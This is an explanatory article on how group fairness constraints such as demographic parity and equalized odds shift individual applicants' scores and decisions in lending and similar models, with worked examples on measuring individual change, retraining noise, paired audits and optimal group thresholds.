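# How group fairness constraints change individual scores and decisions

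## What a group fairness constraint asks for, and what it leaves open

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a place in a treatment programme. A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that takes facts about a person and returns a number. For a lender, the number is usually an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. These models often give better results to one group than to another, for example to men than to women. A group fairness constraint requires some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal or nearly equal across groups.

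Developers usually judge an adjusted model by its accuracy and the remaining gap between groups. Neither figure shows whether a particular applicant's score rose or fell, or whether an approval became a rejection. Finding that out requires running two models on the same people. Developers train the baseline model for accuracy alone and get the fair model by applying the constraint. The name "fair model" is a convention and doesn't imply that the model's decisions are just.

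### Scores, thresholds and why groups differ

A score is the number a model gives a person. A lender turns scores into decisions by approving applicants above a threshold and rejecting those below it. The lender normally sets the threshold by expected profit. If a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a default costs *l*, then lending to someone who repays with probability *p* is worthwhile when *pg* exceeds (1 − *p*)*l*, that is, when *p* exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) studies 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assumes a lender who breaks even at an 82 percent chance of no default. That lender loses about four and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

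The running example is a lender with 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The baseline model approves 400 people in group A and 60 in group B, so the selection rate (the share of a group that gets the loan) is 50 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B.

A gap like that can appear even when the scores are accurate and everyone faces the same threshold. For example, two groups might both have accurate scores that average 0.6. Everyone in the first group scores 0.6, while half of the second group scores 0.4 and half scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. The error rates also differ. The lender turns away every good borrower in the first group but only a third of those in the second, and it lends to a quarter of the second group's future defaulters. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*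 (2017) makes the same point with two hypothetical populations of equal average risk. Approval rates depend on how much of each group's distribution lies above the threshold, which the average does not determine.

The causes of gaps in real lending are harder to separate. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, analysed more than 30 million American home purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. After controlling for the lender and applicants' finances, they found Black applicants 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than white applicants. Observable characteristics explained at most 41 percent of the gap. The rest could reflect unequal treatment, information that lenders have but the public records lack, or both.

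### Three criteria

Write *G* for an applicant's group, *Y* for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and *Ŷ* for the decision (1 if the lender approves). Demographic parity requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

The lender must approve the same share of each group. When the output is a score rather than a yes or no, the scores must have the same distribution in both groups, so that any common threshold selects the same share of each.

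Hardt and colleagues objected that this rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. They proposed two alternatives that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B),$$

so that among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds extends this to people who would default:

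$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

Good borrowers then have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and the same is true of bad borrowers. That is, the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

The same decisions can satisfy one of these criteria and violate another. Suppose that 640 of the 800 applicants in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B would repay, and that the baseline approves applicants as follows.

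| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 384 of 640 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 16 of 160 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |

The baseline already satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but it misses demographic parity by 20 points. It also fails predictive parity, which requires approved borrowers in each group to repay at the same rate. In group A, 96 percent of approved borrowers repay, compared with 80 percent in group B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reviews proofs that several such criteria cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ, except in degenerate cases.

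The criteria also reduce the lender's profit by different amounts. In the 2003 credit data, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a single threshold for all races kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent.

A constraint usually allows some difference between groups, called slack. Five percentage points of slack on demographic parity would permit approval rates of 50 and 45 percent. Some developers instead set a minimum ratio between the two groups' selection rates. Researchers often use 0.8, borrowed from an American legal rule of thumb. In the running example the ratio is 0.6, well below that minimum.

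### Where developers intervene, and what the model may use

Developers can impose a constraint at three points. Before training (pre-processing), they change the data by reweighting or resampling past loan records, or by transforming the features so that they carry less information about group membership. During training (in-processing), they change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for the gap between groups to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. After training (post-processing), they leave the model as it is and adjust its outputs, often by setting a separate threshold for each group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review that counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing.

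A fairness constraint can affect an applicant differently depending on where it is applied. Training with new data or a new objective produces a new model, which may rescore everybody. Adjusting finished outputs starts from the baseline scores and can leave most people's results unchanged. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) mix group-specific thresholds to minimise the expected number of decisions they change. On two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity while changing few decisions. The number of changes was small because of their objective, since none of the three criteria limits how many decisions can change.

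Separately from these distinctions, a model can be attribute-aware, meaning it may use a person's group when it decides, or attribute-blind, meaning it may not, even if developers used group labels to train it. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) expresses the difference through the probability that a person belongs to a particular group given the model's inputs. That probability is always 0 or 1 when the inputs include the person's group, but can lie anywhere between when they don't.

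A model that doesn't take sex as an input must give the same score to a man and a woman whose files are otherwise identical. It can still satisfy a group constraint if training shifts weight to proxies, which are features more common in one group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as an example. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every commonly used feature is at least partly correlated with protected group status. Deleting the column for sex or race therefore doesn't remove that information from the data or bring about parity.

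### Two averages and a thousand people

Suppose the fair model in the running example approves 46 percent of each group, which keeps the total at 460 loans (other ways to close the gap would help and hurt different applicants). Demographic parity then requires 368 approvals in group A and 92 in group B, but it doesn't determine which applicants in each group are approved.

The lender can satisfy demographic parity exactly by changing as few as 64 decisions, rejecting 32 people it had approved in group A and approving 32 it had turned down in group B. At the other extreme, it can also satisfy parity exactly by rejecting all 400 people it had approved in group A and filling the 368 places from the 400 it had turned down. If it does the same in group B, 920 of the 1,000 decisions change.

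A lender would not choose the second, because the model's accuracy would collapse. But requiring accuracy still leaves more than one way to reach parity. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) sketch two fair models with the same accuracy and the same parity. One reaches parity by rejecting a man whom the baseline accepted, the other by accepting a woman whom the baseline rejected. They also trained several fairness methods to similar accuracy and similar parity on five datasets, and recorded whose decisions each method changed. Of all the people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9 percent had it changed by every method.

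Parity also does not guarantee that the right people benefit. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes several ways to satisfy parity while treating individuals badly. A firm can pick unqualified members of a minority so that their later failure seems to justify excluding the rest. An advertiser can show an offer to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of another who are not. This can also happen without malice. If the most talented members of a minority tend to study engineering while those of the majority study finance, a recruiter who looks only at finance graduates will hire equal shares of both groups and miss the best minority candidates.

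The people who stay rejected can also differ between groups in how far they are from approval. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (July 2026) covers loan classifiers trained to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity. It uses each rejected borrower's distance from the approval boundary as a measure of the effort needed to overturn the rejection. Under each criterion, that distance still differed between women and men.

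### Similar people, or the same person

Dwork and colleagues answered these abuses with a requirement of another kind, individual fairness: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Someone, perhaps a regulator, first supplies a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between every two people, near 0 for people who are alike in the relevant respects and near 1 for people who are not. The model *M* gives each person a probability for each outcome, and it must satisfy

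$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With the simplest choice of *D*, two loan applicants at distance 0.05 may differ in their chance of approval by at most five percentage points. The hard part is finding *d*. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks this difficulty has arguably held back practical use of the idea.

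It is easy to confuse individual fairness with the question of who gains and who loses from a group constraint. Individual fairness compares two people under one model. The individual change compares one person under two models:

$$\Delta(x) = f_{\text{fair}}(x) - f_{\text{baseline}}(x),$$

where *f* is the model's output for that person, either a score or a decision.

Dwork's test and individual change can give opposite results. If a fair model lowers every applicant's chance of approval by 0.1, the differences between applicants stay the same. The model then passes Dwork's test if the baseline did, even though every applicant is worse off. Conversely, a man whom both models reject has an individual change of zero, even if the fair model approves a woman with the same file.

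Binns describes a case that involves both comparisons. An employer adjusts a hiring model towards parity, and a man loses an interview as a result. He complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. His lost interview is an individual change. His comparison with the women is an appeal to individual fairness, and a man who would not have been interviewed under either model could make the same appeal.

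Researchers disagree about how deeply group and individual fairness conflict. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report theoretical work in which, under common conditions, the two are compatible only in trivial cases. Binns attributes the conflict to blunt application of the measures and denies that the principles behind them are at odds. The dispute is about pairs of people, so settling it would not show how far any one person's score had moved.

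### The baseline as a reference point

To measure how a constraint changes a person's result, we compare that result with the baseline, which is what she would have received without the constraint. This comparison does not imply that the baseline result was accurate or that she had a claim to it. Whether losing it can wrong her is a separate moral question.

A familiar problem with baselines is that developers may train them on a faulty record of the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of minor drug offences. American police arrest Black and white offenders at different rates for these offences, so a model that predicts future arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Another familiar problem is that features may predict well for one group and poorly for another. Developers may also leave out useful information. For example, a bank that considers neighbourhood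 but ignores income and credit history may refuse creditworthy people who live in risky areas.

We cannot tell from group rates alone whether any of this has happened. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score depends on group membership itself, or on a marker of it such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score depends only on something directly relevant, such as income. The joint statistics for group, outcome and score are exactly the same in both worlds, so any test that uses only those statistics must give the same result for both.

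Corbett-Davies and Goel come closest to defending an unconstrained model as a standard. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, apply one threshold to everyone and accept unequal group rates, because forcing error rates to match often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk. But their argument depends on good estimates, and they show how inaccurate COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool for predicting reoffending, can be. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 percent of the time. The women reoffended at about the same rate as men with a score of five. Correcting such a woman's score from seven to five would change it by two points, and the entire change would remove an error.

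## Measuring the change for the same person

Researchers calculate individual changes (fair output minus baseline output) for people whose records were not used in training, because a model fits its training cases more closely than it will fit new applicants. They then summarise the changes across thousands of people, and the usual summaries can lead to different conclusions about whether outputs changed much.

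### Five applicants scored twice

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores above 0.5, and five applicants get these scores.

| Applicant | Group | Baseline score | Fair score | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | A | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 | yes → yes |
| Anton | A | 0.62 | 0.45 | −0.17 | yes → no |
| Beth | B | 0.55 | 0.58 | +0.03 | yes → yes |
| Bianca | B | 0.48 | 0.61 | +0.13 | no → yes |
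| Bridget | B | 0.30 | 0.39 | +0.09 | no → no |

The baseline approves both men and one of the three women. The fair model approves one of the two men and two of the three women, so the gap in selection rates falls from 67 percentage points to 17. The common measures of individual change have the following values.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flips | People whose decision changes, divided by everyone | 2 of 5 (40%) |
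| Flips up and down, by group | No-to-yes and yes-to-no decisions, counted separately in each group | A: 0 up, 1 down; B: 1 up, 0 down |
| Mean change | Average change, keeping the signs | 0 |
| Mean absolute change | Average change, ignoring the signs | 0.10 |
| Largest change | Biggest change, ignoring the signs | 0.17 |
| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in reversed order, divided by all pairs | (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 |

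The overall selection rate is 60 percent under both models and the mean change is zero, so someone who saw only those two figures could miss that Anton has lost his loan. The selection rate stays the same whenever as many denials become approvals as approvals become denials. Reporting a separate rate for each group doesn't solve this. In the running example, changing 64 decisions and changing 920 gave the same two group rates.

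The share of flips does count Anton and Bianca, but it depends heavily on the threshold. A person flips only if the threshold lies between their scores under the two models. If the lender approved only people above 0.75, Adam would be the only person to flip. Anton's larger loss would not be counted, because both models would reject him. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) uses this condition to show that the share of a group that flips is at most the share whose distance from the threshold is no larger than their change in score. A group with many members close to the threshold can therefore have many flips even if its scores barely move. Changes that cause no flip can also matter. Adam's 0.08 loss could cost him money if the lender uses scores to set interest rates.

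The mean absolute change would be 0.10 if all five people's scores had changed by 0.10, or if one person's score had changed by 0.50 and the others not at all. Reporting the largest change as well distinguishes these cases. In a big dataset the largest change may come from a single odd record, so researchers can add upper percentiles. If the 99th percentile is 0.20, then 99 percent of people's scores changed by 0.20 or less, but the other 100 in every 10,000 may have changed by more. Separate percentiles for losses and gains are also useful, because a loss of 0.20 and a gain of 0.20 have the same absolute value.

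Kendall's tau measures order. It is 1 if both models rank everyone identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Three of the ten pairs change places here: Anton with Beth, Anton with Bianca, and Beth with Bianca. The first two are swaps between groups, which a constraint will often need in order to close a gap. The third is a re-ranking within group B. Calculating tau inside each group separates the two kinds, and gives 1 for the men and 0.33 for the women. (Krco and colleagues cite work by Goethals, Calders and Martens that found uneven effects of fairness methods on individuals' rankings.)

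Tau doesn't measure the size of a change. If the fair model lowered every score by 0.2, tau would be 1, but Anton and Beth would both lose their loans. Conversely, measures based on score size, such as the mean absolute change, can be large even when no decision changes. This would happen if a fair model halved every score and the lender halved the threshold.

### Why the average change can be zero

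A mean change of zero is sometimes a mathematical consequence of how developers fitted the fair model. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, study constraints on causes. Developers decide which routes from group membership to the outcome are unacceptable, for example a direct effect of sex on predicted income, and require the effect along those routes to be zero. The paper then derives the most accurate prediction that meets the requirement. Measured by squared error, it is

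$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{baseline}}(x) - \Theta\,\frac{D(x)}{\sigma^2},$$

where Θ is the size of the unacceptable effect in the baseline, *D*(*x*) is how strongly a change to this person's prediction would alter that effect, and σ² is the average of *D*(*x*)² over the population.

The average of *D*(*x*) is zero, so the individual changes also average to zero. If they averaged −0.1, developers could add 0.1 to every prediction, which would reduce the squared error without changing the difference between the groups, so the original changes couldn't have been the best available. Because the mean is zero whether the unacceptable effect was tiny or enormous, it doesn't show how much individual predictions changed.

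In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, an imaginary population has a feature *x* spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people with high values mostly belong to group 1. The baseline predicts 0.5 + 0.2*x*, plus 0.75 for members of group 1, and the constraint requires the average effect of group membership to be zero. Putting these numbers into the formula shows that predictions fall by an average of 0.27 in group 1 and rise by an average of 0.27 in group 0. But the prediction for a member of group 1 falls by only 0.15 if *x* = 2, and by 1.12 if *x* = −2. Only 12 percent of people with *x* = −2 belong to group 1, and the optimal solution changes the predictions for such rare people the most because adjusting them does the most to remove the group effect.

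Subtracting 0.75 from every score in group 1 is a cruder method that also removes the effect. Its mean squared change is 0.28, compared with 0.10, but nobody loses more than 0.75. Minimising the mean squared change can therefore increase the largest individual loss.

The zero-average result applies to these causal constraints with squared error. Nabi and Benkeser also use cross-entropy, a common measure of error for yes-or-no outcomes. In that case, the formula also weights each person's change by the uncertainty of her fair prediction, so the gains and losses need not cancel.

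### Comparing members of the same group

Lazri, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness*, propose a measure for the kind of swap that happened to Beth and Bianca. Two mappings from people to scores satisfy within-group fairness if, for every two members *i* and *j* of the same group, the signed distance between their scores is nearly the same under both:

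$$\left|\,[f_{\text{fair}}(j) - f_{\text{fair}}(i)] - [f_{\text{baseline}}(j) - f_{\text{baseline}}(i)]\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Rearranging the terms turns the left side into |Δ(*j*) − Δ(*i*)|, so the definition requires members of the same group to have nearly equal individual changes. Lazri and colleagues count the share of same-group pairs that violate this requirement. The five applicants form four such pairs, and three violate it when ε = 0.05.

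The formula is meant to preserve both order and distance, but it guarantees order only for people whose baseline scores are more than ε apart. Beth's and Bianca's changes differ by 0.10, so the pair satisfies the formula with ε = 0.10 even though they have swapped places.

In an example from the same paper, two women apply for loans and score 0.50 and 0.25, while two men, Carl and Dan, score 0.75 and 0.50. A loan officer can make the two groups' score distributions equal by cutting Carl to 0.25, which puts him below Dan, or by cutting Carl to 0.50 and Dan to 0.25. Across the four applicants, the mean change is −0.125 and the mean absolute change is 0.125 in both cases, but Carl loses 0.50 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Lazri and colleagues prefer the second because they take the most accurate scores to be the fairest way to compare people in the same group. That assumption depends on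 the quality of the baseline scores. If they overrated Carl relative to Dan, the second option would keep that error by preserving the men's order.

Within-group fairness also doesn't prevent a whole group from losing together. If everyone's score in the group falls by 0.2, every pair still passes. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this in a hospital, although it involves new medical data and no fairness constraint. The researchers added laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. In one version, they froze the original model and added a separate term for the laboratory results. Patients without results kept their old order relative to one another but fell behind patients who had them. An alert list of the riskiest 20 percent of patients included 7.3 percent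 of the admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8 percent when the researchers retrained the model on its old inputs.

### Two baseline models also disagree

Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the starting values or the order of the records. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Two baseline models trained on the same data with different seeds will give some people different scores or decisions, though neither has a fairness constraint. A study that attributes every difference between a baseline and a fair model to the constraint will therefore overstate its effect. As a control, researchers need to retrain the baseline with a new seed, measure how much the two baselines differ, and subtract that amount from the difference between the baseline and the fair model.

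$$\text{excess} = \text{flips}(\text{baseline, fair}) - \text{flips}(\text{baseline, retrained baseline})$$

Siddappa and colleagues used this kind of control to study changes in how patients were ranked. They took pairs that the original model had ranked correctly, in which one patient was later admitted and the other wasn't. Among patients without laboratory results, the model with the new data reversed 5.7 percent of these pairs, while ordinary retraining reversed 4.0 percent. The new data therefore accounted for about 1.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.3), less than a third of the apparent effect. When the researchers added text from chest X-ray reports to a model of critical illness, both figures were 3.5 percent, so the text accounted for almost none of the reversals.

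Disagreement between baselines falls mostly on particular people. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure it with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If *B*₁ of *B* models give her a yes and *B*₀ give her a no, it is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

If 70 of 100 models approve someone, two models picked at random disagree about her 42 percent of the time, so her self-consistency is 0.58. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, on resampled versions of the COMPAS reoffending data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was around 0.5, so their predictions were close to a coin toss. The results come from older, conventional models and a small dataset. The study varied the training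 data rather than the seed, but the measure works for either.

Subtracting flip rates can give the wrong answer for these borderline people. Let *p* be the share of retrained baseline models that approve a person, and *q* the share of retrained fair models that do. If the runs are independent, two baseline models make different decisions about the person with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a baseline and a fair model do so with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The excess flip rate is the second probability minus the first, (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which is always zero when *p* is 0.5. So if half of the baseline models approve a woman and every fair model rejects her, she has lost any chance of a loan, but her excess flip rate is zero. Comparing *q* with *p* directly shows that her chance of approval fell from 0.5 to 0.

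That comparison takes several runs of both the fair model and the baseline. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on student performance in which baseline models with different seeds mostly agreed. After a fairness intervention, the models agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20 percent their predictions were comparable to a coin flip. Using a single fair model would have shown a definite gain, loss or no change for each of those students, and another seed might have given a different result. The paper reports the standard deviation of each student's score across seeds, and the distribution of those standard deviations over all students, so that students with unstable scores are visible even when most scores are stable.

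When developers only adjust the finished scores of one baseline model, retraining noise doesn't affect the comparison, because both sets of decisions start from the same scores. But the adjustment may be random. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests a threshold-setting tool from Fairlearn, an open-source library. The tool mixes thresholds at random, and the researchers had not set its seed. Its outputs therefore differed between otherwise identical runs, even though the seeds of all the underlying models were fixed.

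Hardware and number format can also change decisions. Zhang and Chu ran the same language model on 204,204 records, switching only to a faster, less precise form of arithmetic. This changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and only some of the people affected were the same. Those changes are negligible for most purposes, but when Zhang and Chu ran a larger model in a compressed 8-bit format, it selected 54 percent of people in an employment task instead of 45 percent. A company that compressed its fair model but not its baseline could easily mistake the effect of compression for the effect of the fairness constraint.

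### Sampling error in paired audits

The held-out people are a sample, so the measured changes also have sampling error. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) analyses audits that compare an updated model with the frozen original on the same people. The same statistics apply to a fair model and its baseline. For each group, divided by true outcome where the criterion requires it, the auditor records four counts: yes from both models, no from both, yes from the baseline but no from the fair model, and the reverse. The last two are the flips in each direction. The auditor needs all four to recover each model's own rates.

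Results are less certain for small groups. Suppose the lender in the running example changes 32 decisions in each group. That is 4 percent of group A's 800 applicants, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.4 points, and 16 percent of group B's 200 applicants, with a margin of about 5 points.

The change in the gap between groups is harder to estimate than the number of flips. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the original model has a true positive rate of 50 percent in both groups and the updated model has rates of 50 and 55 percent, so the true gap grows by 5 points. In a finite sample, the original model's two rates will rarely be exactly equal, and the absolute gap is positive whichever group's rate is higher. With 500 actual positives in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original model's estimated gap averages about 2 points, even though its true gap is zero. The estimate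 of the updated model's gap is almost unbiased, so the audit shows an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but leaves it centred on about 3. The audit would also understate the effect of a successful fairness constraint, since a true fall from 5 points to zero would look like a fall of about 3.

An audit's conclusion can depend as much on the statistical method as on the data. In 2,000 simulated audits of true positive rates, Ceross and Zhu compared two standard methods for constructing a 95 percent interval from the same observations. The intervals had equal widths but different positions. Switching from one method to the other raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that the gap had shrunk, when it hadn't shrunk by the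 stated margin of half a point. Auditors should choose the method and the margin before they look at the results.

None of these intervals covers the noise from retraining, because they treat both models as fixed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that in speech recognition for Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread across six training seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the sampling interval from a single run. Estimating the noise also takes enough data. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, reports that a first attempt with four patient cases was misleading.

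### What an outside auditor would need

An outside auditor often has access only to the model in use. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) assumes an auditor who can't see the model's parameters or training data. Such an auditor can use decisions and group labels to estimate the gap in selection rates, but can't measure the change for each person without a second set of outputs to compare.

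For the basic paired comparison, the auditor needs query access to both models and a set of held-out records that include group membership. Krco and colleagues designed their set of tests, FRAME, to work with this level of access. The company would have to keep its baseline model, or train one if it built the constraint in from the start. It should supply scores and thresholds as well as decisions, since decisions alone would show only which decisions changed.

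The retraining control also requires either several versions of both models or the training data, code and settings to make them. The auditor needs the seeds of any random adjustment and the number format in which each model runs. Group labels may be held separately. Lazri and colleagues describe lenders where a compliance team has access to protected attributes but the model developers don't.

Measuring how far someone's score moved doesn't require true outcomes, but they are needed to check equal opportunity or equalized odds and to find out whether a change corrected an error. In lending, these outcomes are missing for rejected applicants, because the lender never observes whether they would have repaid.

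## How parity moves thresholds and scores when group membership is known

A lender that can see which group an applicant belongs to can reach demographic parity without retraining its model, by keeping the baseline scores and giving each group its own threshold. In the running example, the lender approves 50 percent of the 800 applicants in group A and 30 percent of the 200 in group B, and it has to close that gap.

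| Route | Approval rate in both groups | A: yes → no | B: no → yes | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject more people in A | 30% | 160 | 0 | 300 |
| Accept more people in B | 50% | 0 | 40 | 500 |
| Keep the number of loans | 46% | 32 | 32 | 460 |

Closing the gap by rejecting more people in A takes four times as many flips as closing it by approving more people in B, because group A is four times as large. One rejection in A lowers that group's approval rate by 0.125 percentage points, while one approval in B raises its rate by 0.5 points. Changing decisions only in the smaller group always takes the fewest flips. If the smaller group has the higher approval rate, those flips are rejections.

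*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) studies decision-makers who can't hand out more approvals, such as a university with a fixed number of places. Every extra approval in one group then requires a rejection in the other, so decisions change in pairs. The decision-maker can reach demographic parity by approving the same top-scoring share of each group (here the top 46 percent). Each pair includes one member of each group, so there can't be more pairs than members of the smaller group. In an experiment with American census data on income, Goethals and colleagues removed members of the disadvantaged group at random and found that the smaller the group became, the less parity reduced the model's precision.

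### The optimal pair of thresholds

A lender that wants to protect its profit would consider how much each flip costs as well as the number of flips. Suppose that it loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, which puts the baseline threshold at 0.75, and that around this threshold each 0.01 of score covers 1 percent of each group. Rejecting someone in A who scores *p* costs the lender an amount proportional to *p* − 0.75, and approving someone in B who scores *p* costs an amount proportional to 0.75 − *p*. Flipping people right at the threshold costs almost nothing, so the lender should start with them and work outwards.

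It should not work outwards at the same pace in both groups. If it had reached 0.79 in A and 0.71 in B, the next flip would cost the same in either group, but a flip in B would close four times as much of the gap. The lender should therefore continue in B until the next flip there costs four times as much as the next flip in A. At that point, B's threshold has moved four times as far as A's. Write *c* for the baseline threshold, π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> for the groups' shares of the population, and λ for the strength of the push needed to close the gap. The lender approves an applicant when

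$$p > c + \frac{\lambda}{\pi_A} \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad p > c - \frac{\lambda}{\pi_B} \ \text{ in group B}.$$

In the running example, λ is 0.032, and the thresholds become 0.79 for group A and 0.59 for group B. Four percent of group A scores between 0.75 and 0.79, and 16 percent of group B scores between 0.59 and 0.75. Each range contains 32 people, so with these numbers the most profitable rule under parity still makes 460 loans.

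This rule costs the lender the profit from about 13 repaid loans. Accepting 40 more people in B would cost the profit from 16, even though it changes fewer decisions, because the last few of the 40 are much riskier than anyone the lender would otherwise approve. Rejecting 160 more people in A would cost the profit from at least 96, since only 16 of the 400 people approved in A default.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that the best classifier under a parity constraint is a shifted threshold on the estimated probability. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests. The lemma implies that a tester with a limited allowance of false alarms should use it on the cases with the largest benefit per unit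 of allowance. Here the allowance is the permitted gap between the groups. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* covers any baseline threshold and writes the shift as λ times the share of the population outside the group. The shift is therefore 0.2λ for group A and 0.8λ for group B, the same ratio of one to four.

### Who flips and who doesn't

The decision changes only for people who score between their group's old and new thresholds. An applicant in A with a score of 0.80 keeps her loan, one with 0.77 loses it, and one with 0.70 is refused under either threshold. The change only takes loans away in A and only adds them in B. No one loses a loan while a lower-ranked member of her own group receives one. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) calls this property "envy-free" and proves that the optimal classifier generally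 lacks it when the model is not allowed to use group membership.

These guarantees assume that the baseline model also used group membership. If it ignored sex, adding sex would change the scores, as it would for the women in Broward County whose risk COMPAS overstated. Those corrections can move people across a threshold in either direction before the lender applies any parity constraint.

If some gap is permitted, the lender raises λ from zero only until the gap shrinks to the permitted size. In the running example, permitting a gap of 5 points puts the thresholds at 0.78 and 0.63, changes the decisions for 24 people in each group, and lowers the cost from about 13 under exact parity to about 7. Closing the last few points of the gap adds the most to the cost because it changes decisions for the people furthest from the baseline threshold.

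The same pattern appears in an earlier experiment on census income data in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024). Tightening the permitted gap from 14 points to 10 lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 80.5 percent. Tightening it from 4 points to zero lowered accuracy twice as much, from 79.7 to 79.1 percent.

The number of flips also depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. Suppose group B's scores were only half as dense there. B's threshold would still move four times as far as A's, but it would pass fewer people. The lender would reject 53 more people in A and approve 27 more in B, and the total would fall from 460 loans to about 433. The most profitable rule therefore doesn't generally preserve the number of approvals. Where scores are sparse or clustered, a slightly tighter constraint can also make a threshold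 jump.

If many applicants are tied at a score of exactly 0.75, the lender may be able to reach parity by changing the decisions for some of them and leaving both thresholds where they are. Zeng and colleagues note that this doesn't reduce accuracy, because the lender was indifferent about these applicants. But the lender has to treat people with identical scores differently, and under the optimal rule it chooses among them at random.

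Equal opportunity also produces one threshold per group, but it multiplies the baseline threshold by a factor for each group instead of adding a constant, as parity does. This is because an approval counts towards equal opportunity only if the person would repay, so flipping the decision for someone with a high score does more to close the gap than flipping it for someone with a low score. In the running example, the baseline already satisfies equal opportunity, so the constraint would not change any decisions.

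Some models sort people into more than two categories, such as low, medium and high risk. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to these cases. When the group is known, the model adds a bonus or penalty to each category's probability and chooses the category with the highest total. As in the two-category rule in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021), the adjustment contains a term divided by the group's share of the population, so small groups tend to receive larger adjustments.

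### Matching whole distributions of scores

A lender who only approves or rejects applicants can satisfy demographic parity with a separate threshold for each group, although the groups' scores remain unequal. An employer who uses predictions to set salaries needs the stricter form of demographic parity, in which every group has the same distribution of predictions.

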